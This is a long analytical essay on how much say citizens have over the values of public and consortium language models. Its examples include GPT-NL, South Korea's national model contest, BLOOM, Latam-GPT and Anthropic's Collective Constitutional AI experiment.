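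The team also had to decide which harmful requests the model should refuse, but initially put this off. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues left safety off the first list of fine-tuning priorities because they had no data for it and thought preference training might suit it better. These are sensible engineering reasons, but they made a decision of obvious public interest depend on which datasets happened to be available.

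The Dutch team kept more control than the Swiss team in one respect, because it excluded openly available example answers written by other language models. Its model should therefore be less exposed to the commercial chatbot habits that Apertus may have picked up from WildChat.

One outside group, the organisations that supply text, has an official place in GPT-NL. These libraries, publishers and others can join its Content Board, which TNO says gives them a voice in the model's future. The KB, the national library, has sat on the board since 2024 and says it gets a say in return for content. If a supplier wants to leave, TNO will either try to keep its material out of the model's answers or keep paying for it until a new version appears. TNO publishes the rules of these agreements.

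An important decision about the data matches the suppliers' interests. The project uses only text for which it has positive permission, according to Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026). European law would also have let it use web pages whose owners had not opted out, but it declined, and it left out Wikipedia too. The analysis describes this policy as close to what many rights holders would like copyright law to be. It doesn't show that the board caused the policy, which the developers may have preferred from the start.

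Either way, the choice affects whose words the model learns from. News archives and government records contain more text by journalists and officials than by people who write on forums or personal websites. It is unknown whether this changes the model's answers on contested questions. But organisations that had something the developers needed got a say in decisions, and individual citizens, who had only their taxes and votes, did not. Similarly, Open Future observes that large publishers could negotiate but individual authors had no realistic way to make a deal.

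GPT-NL's documentation is good in parts. The developers publish their code, and *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes the portion of the training data that anyone may use, including 36 billion Dutch tokens found in no other pretraining corpus. For copyrighted text, TNO planned to publish only metadata. It releases the weights under a controlled licence so that it knows who has the model and can tell them about changes. This helps when a supplier withdraws its material, but it makes independent testing harder. In June 2026, Open Future reported that the public could not use the model and that nobody with access had described its performance on the record.

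Publishing technical reports still helped a critic of the model. TNO published benchmark results in late 2025, and in 2026 Edwin Rijgersberg, who had led the forensic institute's part of the project, used them to criticise the model's Dutch. Critics can do the same for values only if someone measures the model's values and publishes the results.

### South Korea's contest

South Korea's government runs a competition among companies instead of building a model itself. As Nam (2026) explains in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, the contest began in June 2025 and aimed to reach at least 95% of the performance of the leading global models. The government first picked five teams. By August 2026 three remained, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage.

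The companies decide how their models behave, and the science ministry influences them through the scoring. For the second round, Seo (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개*, gives the following breakdown:

| Judge | Points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ten outside experts from industry, universities and research institutes | 35 |
| Artificial Analysis, an international benchmarking firm | 25 |
| A state agency's benchmark in seven areas | 15 |
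| 49 heads of AI start-ups | 15 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 |

The state benchmark covered mathematics, knowledge, long texts, reliability, Korean, following instructions and safety. If all seven areas counted equally, safety was worth about two points in a hundred. A company preparing for this contest had good reason to improve its model's arithmetic but very little reason to consult anyone about how the model discusses religion or North Korea.

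For its new public panel, the ministry drew 200 people at random from about 1,400 applicants, with quotas for age and sex, and then checked for conflicts of interest. In the briefing that Ahn (2026) transcribes in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*, Vice-Minister Ryu Je-myung said that the panel's scores had not affected who was eliminated. The experts' marks for the best and worst teams were only 2.4 points apart, so a panel with ten points to give could change the result of a close round if it strongly preferred one model. In this round, though, its favourite, LG's model, got 7.6 out of 10, compared with an average of 7.03.

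Even a decisive panel would have had only narrow influence. Its members could prefer one finished product to another, as customers do, but they could not tell any company to change its model. On Arnstein's ladder this is consultation, though the members' preferences were guaranteed a small weight.

A losing company had more rights than a member of the public. Motif Technologies, the team eliminated in August, filed an objection and asked the ministry for detailed scores and criteria. Ryu had earlier declined to say how Motif did on individual criteria, arguing that this might harm the company. Two days after he declined, the ministry published the top score and the average in each category. According to *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026), Motif's model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of Upstage's 37, SK Telecom's 35 and LG's 31.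 The ministry defended its weighting and promised a decision within 15 days. Three teams were still in the contest in October. The contest has an appeals procedure with a deadline, but it exists to protect competitors. Someone who thinks the winning model treats migrants unfairly has no standing to use it.

The ministry can also change the contest's purpose. In September it was reviewing whether to hold the final evaluation, although the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the project would continue. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that in October the government announced a separate programme for a more powerful model and said the existing contest would move towards uses in particular industries. The state will invest in the new programme by buying shares. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026)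 reports that the programme is due to start in March 2027, a month after the contest's two finalists are due to emerge. Shares might give the government a lasting say in a company's decisions, if ministers want to use them that way, but they don't by themselves give citizens any new right.

Professor Lee Kwang-suk criticises the whole approach in a column for the magazine Hankyoreh 21, *소버린 AI 시대, 우리가 기억해야 할 것들* (2026). He accepts that a country might want models suited to its own language and culture, but objects that ordinary people have no voice in the effort. In the 1980s, amateurs, university computer clubs and scientists adapted imported computers to the Korean alphabet and gave their programs away. In the late 1990s, a mass campaign saved a Korean word processor from a deal with Microsoft. Today, he argues, officials and large companies have taken over the language of sovereignty,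 and advocates from the companies have moved into senior government posts. Bae himself used to head LG AI Research, one of the three remaining contestants.

Lee Kwang-suk complains that citizens appear in this policy mainly as a source of training data. He says nobody has properly asked them what kind of public model they want, whether they consent to the use of their data, or how to share the profits. He also doubts that there is a single culture to protect, because Korean includes dialects, the speech of different generations and classes, and the languages of migrants. A model of standard Korean could push these aside. If there is no single culture, somebody has to define "our own values" and write them into the model, and Lee asks who that will be.

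His column appeared shortly after the American government had cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, before partly restoring it. The episode gave supporters of a national model a strong argument about security of supply, but it has no bearing on his question, since a handful of executives could still choose the values of a Korean model that no foreign government could cut off.

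### Cities

Most cities and towns that use language models deploy models built by others. One example is Gem, a chatbot that answers residents' questions for almost thirty Dutch municipalities and had nearly 70,000 conversations in 2024. According to Digital Government, 27 local councils are trying out GPT-NL in Gem. TNO says the trial will assess the quality of answers to questions that matter to the municipalities.

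Local politicians have little say over the values built into a model their council buys, but they control a good deal of what residents see. They can choose the documents that the chatbot searches, write its system prompt, restrict it to topics such as rubbish collection and passports, or switch to another model. Residents know where to complain, and public criticism embarrasses a small council more easily than a ministry. The main risk is that a council will treat the purchase as a technical matter and never discuss it.

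Rio de Janeiro has gone further by publishing its own open models through its municipal IT company, IplanRio. One of them, Rio 3.0 Open, was made by giving one of Alibaba's Qwen models additional training. The city controls IplanRio, so few steps separate voters from the developers. But Alibaba had already done the pretraining and most of the post-training, and IplanRio's description of the model mainly covers its results in reasoning, mathematics and programming. To the extent that anyone chose the model's values, it was probably engineers at the two companies.

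Rio shows that a city no longer needs to train a language model from scratch to have its own. A council could focus on writing a few thousand example answers about local controversies and let residents help. This would allow more direct control than any of the national programmes, but only over the subjects in the examples.

### Whether public models empower the state

A short chain from voters to developers is dangerous because a minister who can pass on the public's wishes can also pass on the government's own. A government would be tempted to control a chatbot that millions of people consult about politics.

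A government can impose values on language models without building one itself, as China does. Article 4 of its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, requires services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". It also forbids many kinds of content, including content that incites people to subvert state power. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

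A technical document of February 2024 set numerical thresholds for this. Each provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a human check of answers to at least 1,000 of them, at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set it should answer, so a company cannot comply by refusing to discuss China at all. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

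China's system probably does well on transmission and reach, because companies must show that the required values appear in the answers, and the rules apply to the services that most Chinese people use. It lacks accountability because Chinese citizens cannot vote out the party that defines the values. A public programme that improved its training methods and won more users, but left ministers free to choose the charter, would become more like China's system.

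The American rule is much narrower, covering only language models that federal agencies buy. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires these models to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into the answers unless the user asks for such judgments or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance on applying the order and gave agencies until March 2026 to change their purchasing procedures.

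The order allows suppliers to comply partly by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results, which could help the public learn more about commercial models. But it gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, a description many Americans would dispute. To require neutrality, a government must first decide what counts as partisan. American voters have some influence over the rule because they choose the president, and a later president can revoke it. Companies can still sell the public a model with different values, although training one version for everybody may be cheaper.

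Both governments had to write their demands down because they were dealing with private companies. A ministry that funds a national model could have more influence with less publicity. If an institute's director hopes for another grant, a private remark from the ministry that the model seems hard on the government might be enough to get it changed. The pressure would grow if the state were also the main buyer. Gordon reports that Pak-Sun Ting, founder of a company that makes a Cantonese model, expects governments to be the most likely customers for sovereign AI. In Swissinfo's *Is Swiss AI a powerhouse for democracy?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier gives a reason to worry about democracies too. He told a committee of the US Congress in 2025 that government staff had collected official databases and offered them to private companies, and that this was doing irreparable harm.

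There is little sign that ministers in the five programmes have dictated answers to contested questions. They seem much more interested in benchmark scores and security of supply. This is reassuring about their intentions, but the objection is about what ministers could do, and a new government may have different intentions. The objection is strongest for programmes that a ministry runs directly and whose training outsiders cannot inspect. With a fully open model, a critic could at least compare the old charter and example answers with the new ones and show what changed.

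### Independence from ministers

Schneier is enthusiastic about Apertus, which he sees as proof that a country can build AI without technology billionaires or the profit motive. His position is consistent if the builder is independent of both the government and the market. Democracies have long experience with such bodies, especially public broadcasters, which also use public money to inform people about politics.

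Public broadcasters rely on rules that limit ministers' influence. The BBC's royal charter sets out its mission and protects its editorial independence. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2014 that politicians and officials may hold no more than a third of the seats on the supervisory bodies of ZDF, a national television broadcaster. Most of the other seats go to representatives of groups such as churches, trade unions and employers.

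Switzerland's rules for broadcasters are the most useful comparison, because the country has no equivalent for Apertus. A viewer who thinks a programme misrepresented the debate about veils can complain to an ombudsman. If that fails, an independent complaints authority can rule on whether the programme broke the law, which requires broadcasters to present facts fairly enough for the audience to form its own opinion. Complainants who were not personally affected by the programme need twenty supporters. Either side can appeal the ruling to the Federal Supreme Court. This process holds broadcasters accountable without involving a minister.

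A complaints procedure designed for broadcasting would need changes to cover a chatbot. Everyone who watches a programme sees the same thing, but a chatbot gives different people different answers, and a single bad answer may be an accident. A complainant would have to show a pattern, for example that the model argued against a ban far more often than for it when asked about it in several hundred ways. Anyone with modest computing equipment can run such a test on a small open-weight model. The complaints authority could then order the developers to correct the pattern or justify it under their charter.

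Independence makes a model less responsive to elections. If most Swiss voters wanted to change how the model handles political questions, neither they nor the minister could simply impose that change on the universities. This is appropriate if the purpose is to keep politicians out. The researchers answer mainly to other researchers, who judge them on their publications and test results. They also cannot assume that the public trusts them with this task. In a 2025 ETH Zurich survey on security that Swissinfo cites, AI came last for public trust, scoring 4.3 out of ten.

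Putting social groups on a supervisory board, as German broadcasters do, shifts some power from the minister to organisations that most citizens did not choose. This weakness is greater in the Dutch Content Board, whose members sit on it because they own or hold text. A board could reserve seats for citizens drawn by lot, although they would need enough time and independent advice to avoid simply following the experts.

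Separating the general mandate from its application would have fewer drawbacks. Parliament could debate and adopt a short statement of what a national model is for and how it should treat political disagreement. Ministers would have no say in individual answers, the developers would publish their reasons, and an independent authority would hear complaints. Voters could still change the mandate, but a government would have to do it openly, through legislation. Apertus already has independent developers, published principles and open weights, so Switzerland would mainly have to add the mandate and the complaints authority.

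## BLOOM and other open consortium models

An open consortium, in which institutions and volunteers build a model together, lets people take part directly, whereas voters can influence government programmes only through parliaments and ministries. The best-documented example is BigScience, which built BLOOM in 2021 and 2022.

### How BigScience worked

*BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli et al., 2022) traces the project to talks in late 2020 and early 2021. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing AI models, met people from the two French public bodies behind the Jean Zay supercomputer. They discussed what its nearly 2,700 graphics processors could do for AI, and soon settled on a language model with about 100 billion parameters. Companies were training models of this size in private, without oversight from other researchers or from the people the models might harm.

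More than 1,200 people eventually registered. They joined working groups on subjects such as data governance, model design and law. The number of groups grew from ten to thirty because members could start new ones. By default, every project member could read a group's documents, but only the group could edit them.

Groups decided by consensus. Before moving on, they were supposed to address every concern from participants who had relevant expertise or were directly affected by the decision. This took time, and the supercomputer was available only for a fixed period. When a deadline approached, Hugging Face often assigned its own staff to help, and two of its employees managed the project. Akiki and colleagues, several of whom worked for Hugging Face, think it "far from certain" that BigScience would have succeeded otherwise. The company therefore had a good deal of informal power, although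 nobody formally owned the project.

According to *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), BigScience trained the model on 366 billion tokens, using 384 of Jean Zay's processors for about three and a half months. France provided the computing time through a public grant. The model had 176 billion parameters, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. BigScience released it in July 2022.

### The charter

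BigScience's members drafted an ethical charter through fortnightly meetings and online comments. They adopted the final version by questionnaire, which reached people who had no time for ethical debates but left less room to discuss individual points.

The BigScience charter commits members to inclusivity, diversity, openness, reproducibility and responsibility. BigScience bases its legitimacy on the charter's bottom-up drafting, and members have a right to object to any value they disagree with. But these rules are for running a research project. The charter doesn't discuss how a model should answer a question about religion or migration, and it refers readers to the licence and the documentation for the model's uses.

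Nobody trained BLOOM to follow the charter, although the Swiss team later trained its model to follow its own. Anthropic first published its method for training a model on a constitution in December 2022, five months after BLOOM's release. The charter could affect BLOOM's answers only indirectly, by guiding the people who chose the data. It also helped shape the licence.

### Languages and data

BigScience started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages and looked for fluent speakers to help with each. It then expanded Swahili to the Niger-Congo family, and Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages, on the advice of language communities. Finally, any three members fluent in another language could add it if they agreed to choose the sources and guide the processing.

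This rule gave small groups real power over the training data. The final list of 46 languages includes Basque and Catalan but not German, Russian or Japanese, presumably because no group took those on. The corpus has ten times as much Basque as Swahili, though Swahili has many times more speakers.

Adding a language did not guarantee it a large share of the corpus, however. English made up 30% of the corpus, while the 22 languages of sub-Saharan Africa, nearly half of the list, together made up about 0.03%. The corpus held 170 kilobytes of text in Chitumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, which is about as much as a short novel. In a translation test scored from 0 to 100, BLOOM scored 45 from English into French, 37 from Swahili into English and only 4 from Yoruba into English. A specialised translation model did no better with Yoruba. The choice of languages changed both the data and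 what the model could do, but speakers of the languages with the least text gained little.

Members also helped choose the training texts. Groups such as Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, helped run events where volunteers catalogued 252 sources. Other members chose 456 websites to widen the geographic coverage. BigScience asked some owners, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, for permission to use their texts.

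The filtering involved a more explicit value choice. Le Scao and colleagues point to an earlier project's block list, which was meant to remove pornography but also removed text about gay and transgender people. BigScience's filters were meant to remove only text that wasn't written by people for people, such as spam. Fluent speakers set the thresholds for each language. The team left decisions about content to the people choosing the sources, whom it considered more accountable than an automatic filter.

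A general web crawl still supplied 38% of BLOOM's corpus, partly because the volunteers' sources did not contain enough text to train a model of this size. BigScience did not train a comparison model on ordinary web data, so how its data choices affected BLOOM's answers is unknown. Ceron and colleagues found that differently filtered corpora leaned the same way politically, which suggests that the effect on contested questions may have been small.

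### The licence

BLOOM's licence lets anyone use the model for free but prohibits 13 kinds of use, including giving medical advice and handling immigration or asylum cases. The restrictions also apply to models derived from it. A migration office that wanted to use BLOOM the way the canton of Ticino uses Apertus would therefore have to check whether the licence allowed it.

The licence addressed harm to the public more directly than BigScience's other choices did, but it changed only the terms of use. BLOOM will still produce a medical diagnosis or a fake asylum assessment if prompted, because the licence is a contract with the user and played no part in training. It is also unclear who would take a violator to court, because BigScience never became a legal entity.

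### Why a base model has few deliberate values

BLOOM is a base model, which means it has had no post-training and continues whatever text it receives. If someone types a question about banning the full-face veil, BLOOM might continue with a second survey question, a reader's angry comment or the opening of a newspaper article. It will probably produce more arguments for the ban if the prompt looks like a supporter's speech, and arguments against it if the prompt looks like a human rights group's press release.

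A base model picks up political leanings from training data written by millions of people, and those leanings change with the wording of the prompt. A builder normally has to train a model to set out both sides of an issue or refuse to take one. The *ALIA-40b Model Card* on Hugging Face, which describes a Spanish public base model, warns that the model may produce biased or unsafe text without such training, and strongly recommends more training before deployment.

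BigScience did carry out one kind of post-training, which taught BLOOM to follow instructions. It fine-tuned the model on 83 datasets covering 16 types of task, such as translation and answering questions about a passage, and called the result BLOOMZ. This may also have shifted the model's opinions, since Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary instruction data can do that by accident. But the datasets were not meant to teach a position on contested questions or a way of handling them.

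This was reasonable for a model that researchers wanted to study, but it meant that BigScience's elaborate process left out the decisions that matter most for a public chatbot. Members debated which languages and sources to include and how others might use the model, but not what it should say about abortion or a disputed border.

### Whether open membership gives citizens a voice

Some of the people who joined BigScience clearly had influence. If three Basque speakers had not joined, BLOOM would probably have learned much less Basque. None of the national programmes in Switzerland, the Netherlands or South Korea gives ordinary citizens such direct control over the training data.

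But the members were largely researchers. The charter describes the results as made "by the research community to the research community". Akiki and colleagues could trace contributions to the released work from 365 people, fewer than a third of those who registered. These contributors lived in 38 countries, with the largest group in the United States. Only 24 people answered a survey at the end of the project. Most had a background in computer science, and most had worked without pay. The survey is weak evidence about the whole membership because so few people replied, and those who enjoyed the project may have been more likely to do so.

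Anyone who wanted to contribute needed free time, good English and some technical or academic knowledge. French taxpayers helped pay for the Jean Zay supercomputer, but those who tried to take part would have found discussions in English, spread over thirty groups on a company's messaging system. Even survey respondents complained that English dominated and that it was hard to catch up if they joined late.

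Self-selection is a problem because people who volunteer for a project often want different things from it than people who don't. Researchers benefit from open models and reproducible results, and the charter treats openness and reproducibility as valuable in themselves. A random sample of French taxpayers might have cared more about accurate answers or protecting children, and recruiting more researchers would not have corrected for that difference.

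To counter the problem, BigScience approached grassroots organisations, advocacy groups, national libraries and universities in many countries while its goals were still open, and encouraged people from under-represented groups to chair working groups. This gave the project a wider range of experts. But the Yoruba speakers who chose Yoruba texts did not represent other Yoruba speakers, who had not elected them and could not replace them. Similarly, the consensus rule protected people affected by a decision only if they were already taking part.

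On Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, the active members reached at least the "partnership" rung, while the rest of the public was on the "informing" rung. Open membership therefore gave those who joined a voice and made the builders accountable to one another, but not to citizens.

### What became of BLOOM

The organised work ended with a workshop in May 2022, shortly before the model's release. Some members moved on to follow-up projects, including BigCode, which builds models for programming, and BigLAM, which works with data from libraries, archives and museums. BLOOM remains available, and researchers have continued to use it. *Advancing Equitable AI* (2025), for example, used a smaller version with 7 billion parameters as one of six models in a study of cultural bias about Latin America.

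The charter describes ethics as "an ongoing process" and promises updates when needed. However, BLOOM's weights have not changed since 2022, and its web data dates from February 2021. Someone who now objects to the choice of sources can retrain the model if they have enough hardware, but there is no longer a working group to persuade. A volunteer project can dissolve once its members have met their goals, so it is harder to sustain than a permanent institution. Akiki and colleagues considered setting up a legal entity that could hire staff, but decided it would take too long.

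### OpenEuroLLM and Latam-GPT

Two consortia active in 2026 have more permanent institutions behind them. OpenEuroLLM is building models for the European Union's languages, and Latam-GPT is adapting an existing model for Latin America and the Caribbean.

| | OpenEuroLLM | Latam-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Charles University in Prague, with AMD Silo AI | CENIA, Chile's national centre for AI |
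| Who takes part | 20 research institutions, companies and computing centres | More than 75 institutions that supply data |
| Starting point | Training from scratch | Meta's Llama 3.1 70B |
| State of the models | Small test models by March 2026, with an 8-billion-parameter model planned | Weights of a 70-billion-parameter model released in June 2026 |
| Promised openness | Data, code, weights and evaluation | Code, data and benchmarks |
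| Stated aim for values | "European values and regulations" | Better representation of the region's languages and cultures |
| Public procedure for contested questions | None apparent | None apparent |

OpenEuroLLM solves some of BigScience's practical problems but gives individuals less say. It has a budget of €37.4 million, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM*, so it does not have to rely on volunteers. However, three Basque speakers cannot add their language by volunteering. The Tübingen AI Center's *OpenEuroLLM* explains that the project's mandate covers all of the EU's official languages and some others, and that its researchers have trained small models on different mixtures to find out how much of each language produces the best results. Most of the languages are therefore chosen by political mandate, and performance helps determine how much of each is used. This is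 probably fairer to languages without eager volunteers.

OpenEuroLLM's members are accountable mainly to the EU institutions that fund them. The project's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) names Jan Hajič of Charles University as coordinator and AMD Silo AI as co-leader. AMD Silo AI is a Finnish laboratory that the American chipmaker AMD bought in 2024, so European voters have even less influence over it than over the universities.

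The Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's web page *OpenEuroLLM* promises to train the models in line with European values. This offers little guidance on the veil question because Europeans disagree about it. France and Denmark ban the full-face veil in public places, but Ireland does not. The consortium's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* also promises "community involvement", which can mean anything from reporting errors to voting on a charter. Unless the project sets up a procedure, the researchers responsible for post-training will have to decide what European values require.

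They still have time to do this, since OpenEuroLLM described its flagship models as in preparation in December 2025. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), from a different European project, came with base and instruction-following models, web data, example answers and code, so outsiders can already examine the post-training choices of at least one European consortium.

Latam-GPT has gone furthest in gathering regional text. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* lists court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia among the model's sources. AFP's *Latam-GPT* (2026) reports that Chilean President Gabriel Boric said the region was "at the table" and not "on the menu" when Chile presented the project in February 2026.

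On its Hugging Face page, the Latam-GPT project goes further and calls its model the first of its kind "created completely within Latin America". In *Local Knowledge at a Price* (2026), the researcher Vladimir Araujo replies that this is true of the data collection and training but not of the weights, which began as Meta's.

CENIA built the model by continuing to pretrain Meta's base model on about 297 billion tokens, mostly from the region. The model therefore inherits the leanings of the text Meta originally used, but not the later training in which Meta taught its own assistant how to answer. CENIA did that later training itself, which gave it control over the stage that seems to matter most for values.

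CENIA appears to have used this control mainly to make the model useful. According to the model card on Hugging Face, the example answers were meant to improve how it follows instructions, holds conversations and performs language tasks. The slides for a 2026 talk by Omar Florez, *LatamGPT*, list a further stage of preference training, but the released version has been tuned only on the example answers. The data catalogue and technical report had not yet been published when the card was written, so outsiders could not check how the examples treated political subjects.

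The regional text slightly improved the model's answers about the region. Araujo tested the model on almost 105,000 questions about the region's food, geography, traditions and public figures, and it answered 39.5% correctly, compared with 37.6% for Meta's own assistant built on the same base. But better answers about Peruvian traditions do not give Peruvians a say in how the model discusses Peruvian politics.

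Institutions joined Latam-GPT by providing text, much as publishers and libraries joined the Dutch Content Board. A university in Guatemala can help decide what text about Guatemala the model is trained on. But Guatemalans cannot vote for the Chilean government that backs CENIA, and Chileans, who can, have little reason to base their vote on this issue.

TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) reports that Microsoft signed a two-year memorandum with CENIA in October. Microsoft will provide computing credits, and one of its laboratories will help draw up the technical plan. This need not affect the model's values, but it gives an American company a recognised part in planning that no body of citizens has.

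According to the model card, whoever builds a service on Latam-GPT sets its usage policies, filters and limits. If Uruguay's education ministry adopted the model, it could write its own instructions for political questions and ask Uruguayans what those instructions should be. That would bring the decision closer to the people it affects than a single policy for twenty countries could, as long as the ministry treated it as a public decision rather than leaving it to a contractor.

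## Methods for asking citizens what a model should value

If Uruguay's education ministry did ask Uruguayans how a chatbot should discuss politics, it would have to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how closely it would have to follow the answers. Those decisions largely determine whether citizens have a voice, the second of the five conditions. The main methods compare as follows.

| Method | Who takes part | What it produces | Who has to act on it |
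|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion survey | A sample, ideally random | Percentages for questions the organisers wrote | Usually nobody |
| Citizens' assembly | Dozens or hundreds of people, chosen by lot from those willing to come | Proposals, after hours or days of discussion | Nobody, unless a law or a promise says so |
| Online statement voting | Hundreds or thousands of people | Short statements, with votes for and against | Nobody, unless a law or a promise says so |
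| Data donation | People and institutions that own text | Training material | The builder, if it has signed an agreement about the text |
| Naming vote | Anyone who cares to vote | A name | The builder, at no cost to its control over values |

Surveys, assemblies and statement voting can address values directly. The Apertus team, for example, surveyed Swiss residents about its charter. A company has run the most thorough test of whether such input can change a model.

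### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and then trained a model on the result. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes the process, which a public institute could also use.

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the American population in age, gender, income and region, but its tools could not balance the sample by race. The organisers admitted only people who had recently talked about generative AI and read news about it, because participants in pilots without this screening had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. The screening made the results more usable but excluded people who had paid no attention to AI, although chatbots may affect them too.

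The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding one, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each.

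The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were duplicates, insults, nonsense or technically impossible to follow, which left 275. Some removals were debatable. For example, the moderators rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report it.

Polis also sorted the participants into two groups by their voting patterns. The researchers then gave each statement *s* a score for "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the estimated probabilities that a member of each group agrees with it:

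GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A, *s*) × P(agree | group B, *s*)

If 90% of group A and 80% of group B agree with a statement, it scores 0.72. If everyone in A agrees but only half of B does, it scores 0.5, however small B is. The formula therefore stops a large group from outvoting a small one.

The lowest-scoring statement in the constitution had a score of 0.723, so the first of these examples would have narrowly missed inclusion. This cutoff had no democratic rationale. The researchers had counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas, because they thought training was more likely to succeed with a text of similar length.

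Finally, they merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for choosing between two answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful", and three statements about racism and sexism became a single principle. In Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, an earlier account of the experiment, the team admits that keeping the duplicates might have represented majority opinion better, and that it doesn't know whether merging them was the right choice.

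The method excludes statements that divide the two groups. One statement put the common good above individual rights and another put individual liberty above collective welfare, but both missed the threshold because neither had enough support in both groups. A statement for or against a veil ban would probably have failed for the same reason. The resulting constitution covers what most people accept, such as accuracy and respect, and omits many of the questions on which the public's influence would be easiest to distinguish from coincidence. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between the principles the constitution did include.

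### How the model changed

About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

The researchers trained one model on each constitution, using the same data, settings and random seeds. Any difference between the models should therefore come from the constitutions. This is close to a direct test of influence, because it compares how a model behaves under the public's rules with how it behaves under the company's.

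The two models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4% correct) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%), and human raters found them about equally helpful. In a test for social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions, including disability. Anthropic describes this difference as clear but small. The raters' safety scores also differed slightly, but the paper labels the measure "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it is unclear which model they rated safer.

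The public constitution did not noticeably shift the model's political leaning. Both models answered opinion polls more like liberals than conservatives. The public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to every political group's than the other model's were, probably because the public model declined to give an opinion more often.

The public model was less reserved about factual controversies. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. On the veil question, the public model would probably have been more likely to decline to take a position. Declining is not quite what the participants had asked for, since one of their principles called for "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation". A model can avoid bias by setting out both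 sides or by saying nothing, and people may strongly prefer one to the other.

Nobody directly measured how well either model followed its constitution. The researchers trained both models on the same set of questions, which Anthropic calls "likely a mistake", because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those questions. The team doubts that it could have trained the models without close help from the people who invented the method. A ministry or a small institute would not usually have that help.

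The experiment shows that a text written by the public can change a model, at least slightly, without making it less capable. But Anthropic had not promised to use the results in its products, and Peter and Devlin found that it later adopted only one of the principles.

### Why agreement on principles can mislead

The participants agreed with one another to a surprising extent. Huang and colleagues measured polarisation as 1 − |*a* − *d*|, where *a* and *d* are the shares of voters who agree and disagree with a statement. A score of 0 means everyone is on the same side, and 1 means an even split. The median score was 0.25, which, if nobody passed, would mean seven in eight voters were on the same side.

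That agreement may not hold when the questions are more specific. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes another Polis experiment, run by the think tank Chatham House, the Taiwanese civic group vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute with a grant from OpenAI. When an international group discussed general priorities for governing AI, 307 of its 389 statements received at least 70% agreement. The organisers then asked a youth group of 327 people whether AI should answer questions about matters such as women's rights differently in different cultures, and only 2 of 51 statements reached 70% agreement.

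Some of the young people's votes were also hard to reconcile. They voted 207 to 55 against ChatGPT giving different answers about women's rights in different countries, but 144 to 106 in favor of it reflecting religious traditions in very religious countries. A developer writing an answer about veils for such a country could cite either vote. In a Taiwanese group, 43 of 75 statements on the same subject reached 70%. The groups differed in membership and in what they discussed, and the participants had volunteered, so the figures don't describe any national public.

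Questionnaires about general values have a similar weakness. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Re3Culture, a dataset of answers from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Each participant filled in a standard questionnaire on the importance of ten basic values, including conformity and self-direction. They also chose realistic situations they considered culturally important, ranked the values that mattered in each one and wrote the response they thought right.

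The researchers then checked whether the questionnaire predicted the rankings. They took pairs of values that a person had ranked differently in a particular situation and looked at which one that person had rated higher in the questionnaire. The questionnaire matched the ranking's order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The true link may be somewhat stronger, because a language model translated the values people named into the ten categories and may have made mistakes.

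People's priorities also changed with the subject. They gave conformity more weight than self-direction on questions about law, rights and social justice (0.20 against 0.15), but much less than self-direction on questions about personal life choices (0.12 against 0.36). A veil ban concerns both law and personal choice, so a government that knew how highly its citizens valued conformity in general would still not know how they wanted a chatbot to discuss the ban.

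Users asked which of two answers they prefer often choose for reasons other than the answers' values. Yao and colleagues examined the reasons that users in an earlier study had given for their preferences in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the answer's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. The feedback that Apertus's developers expect from Lumo users could therefore mislead them. A user might approve of an answer about veils because it was clear, and the developers might conclude that its position was popular.

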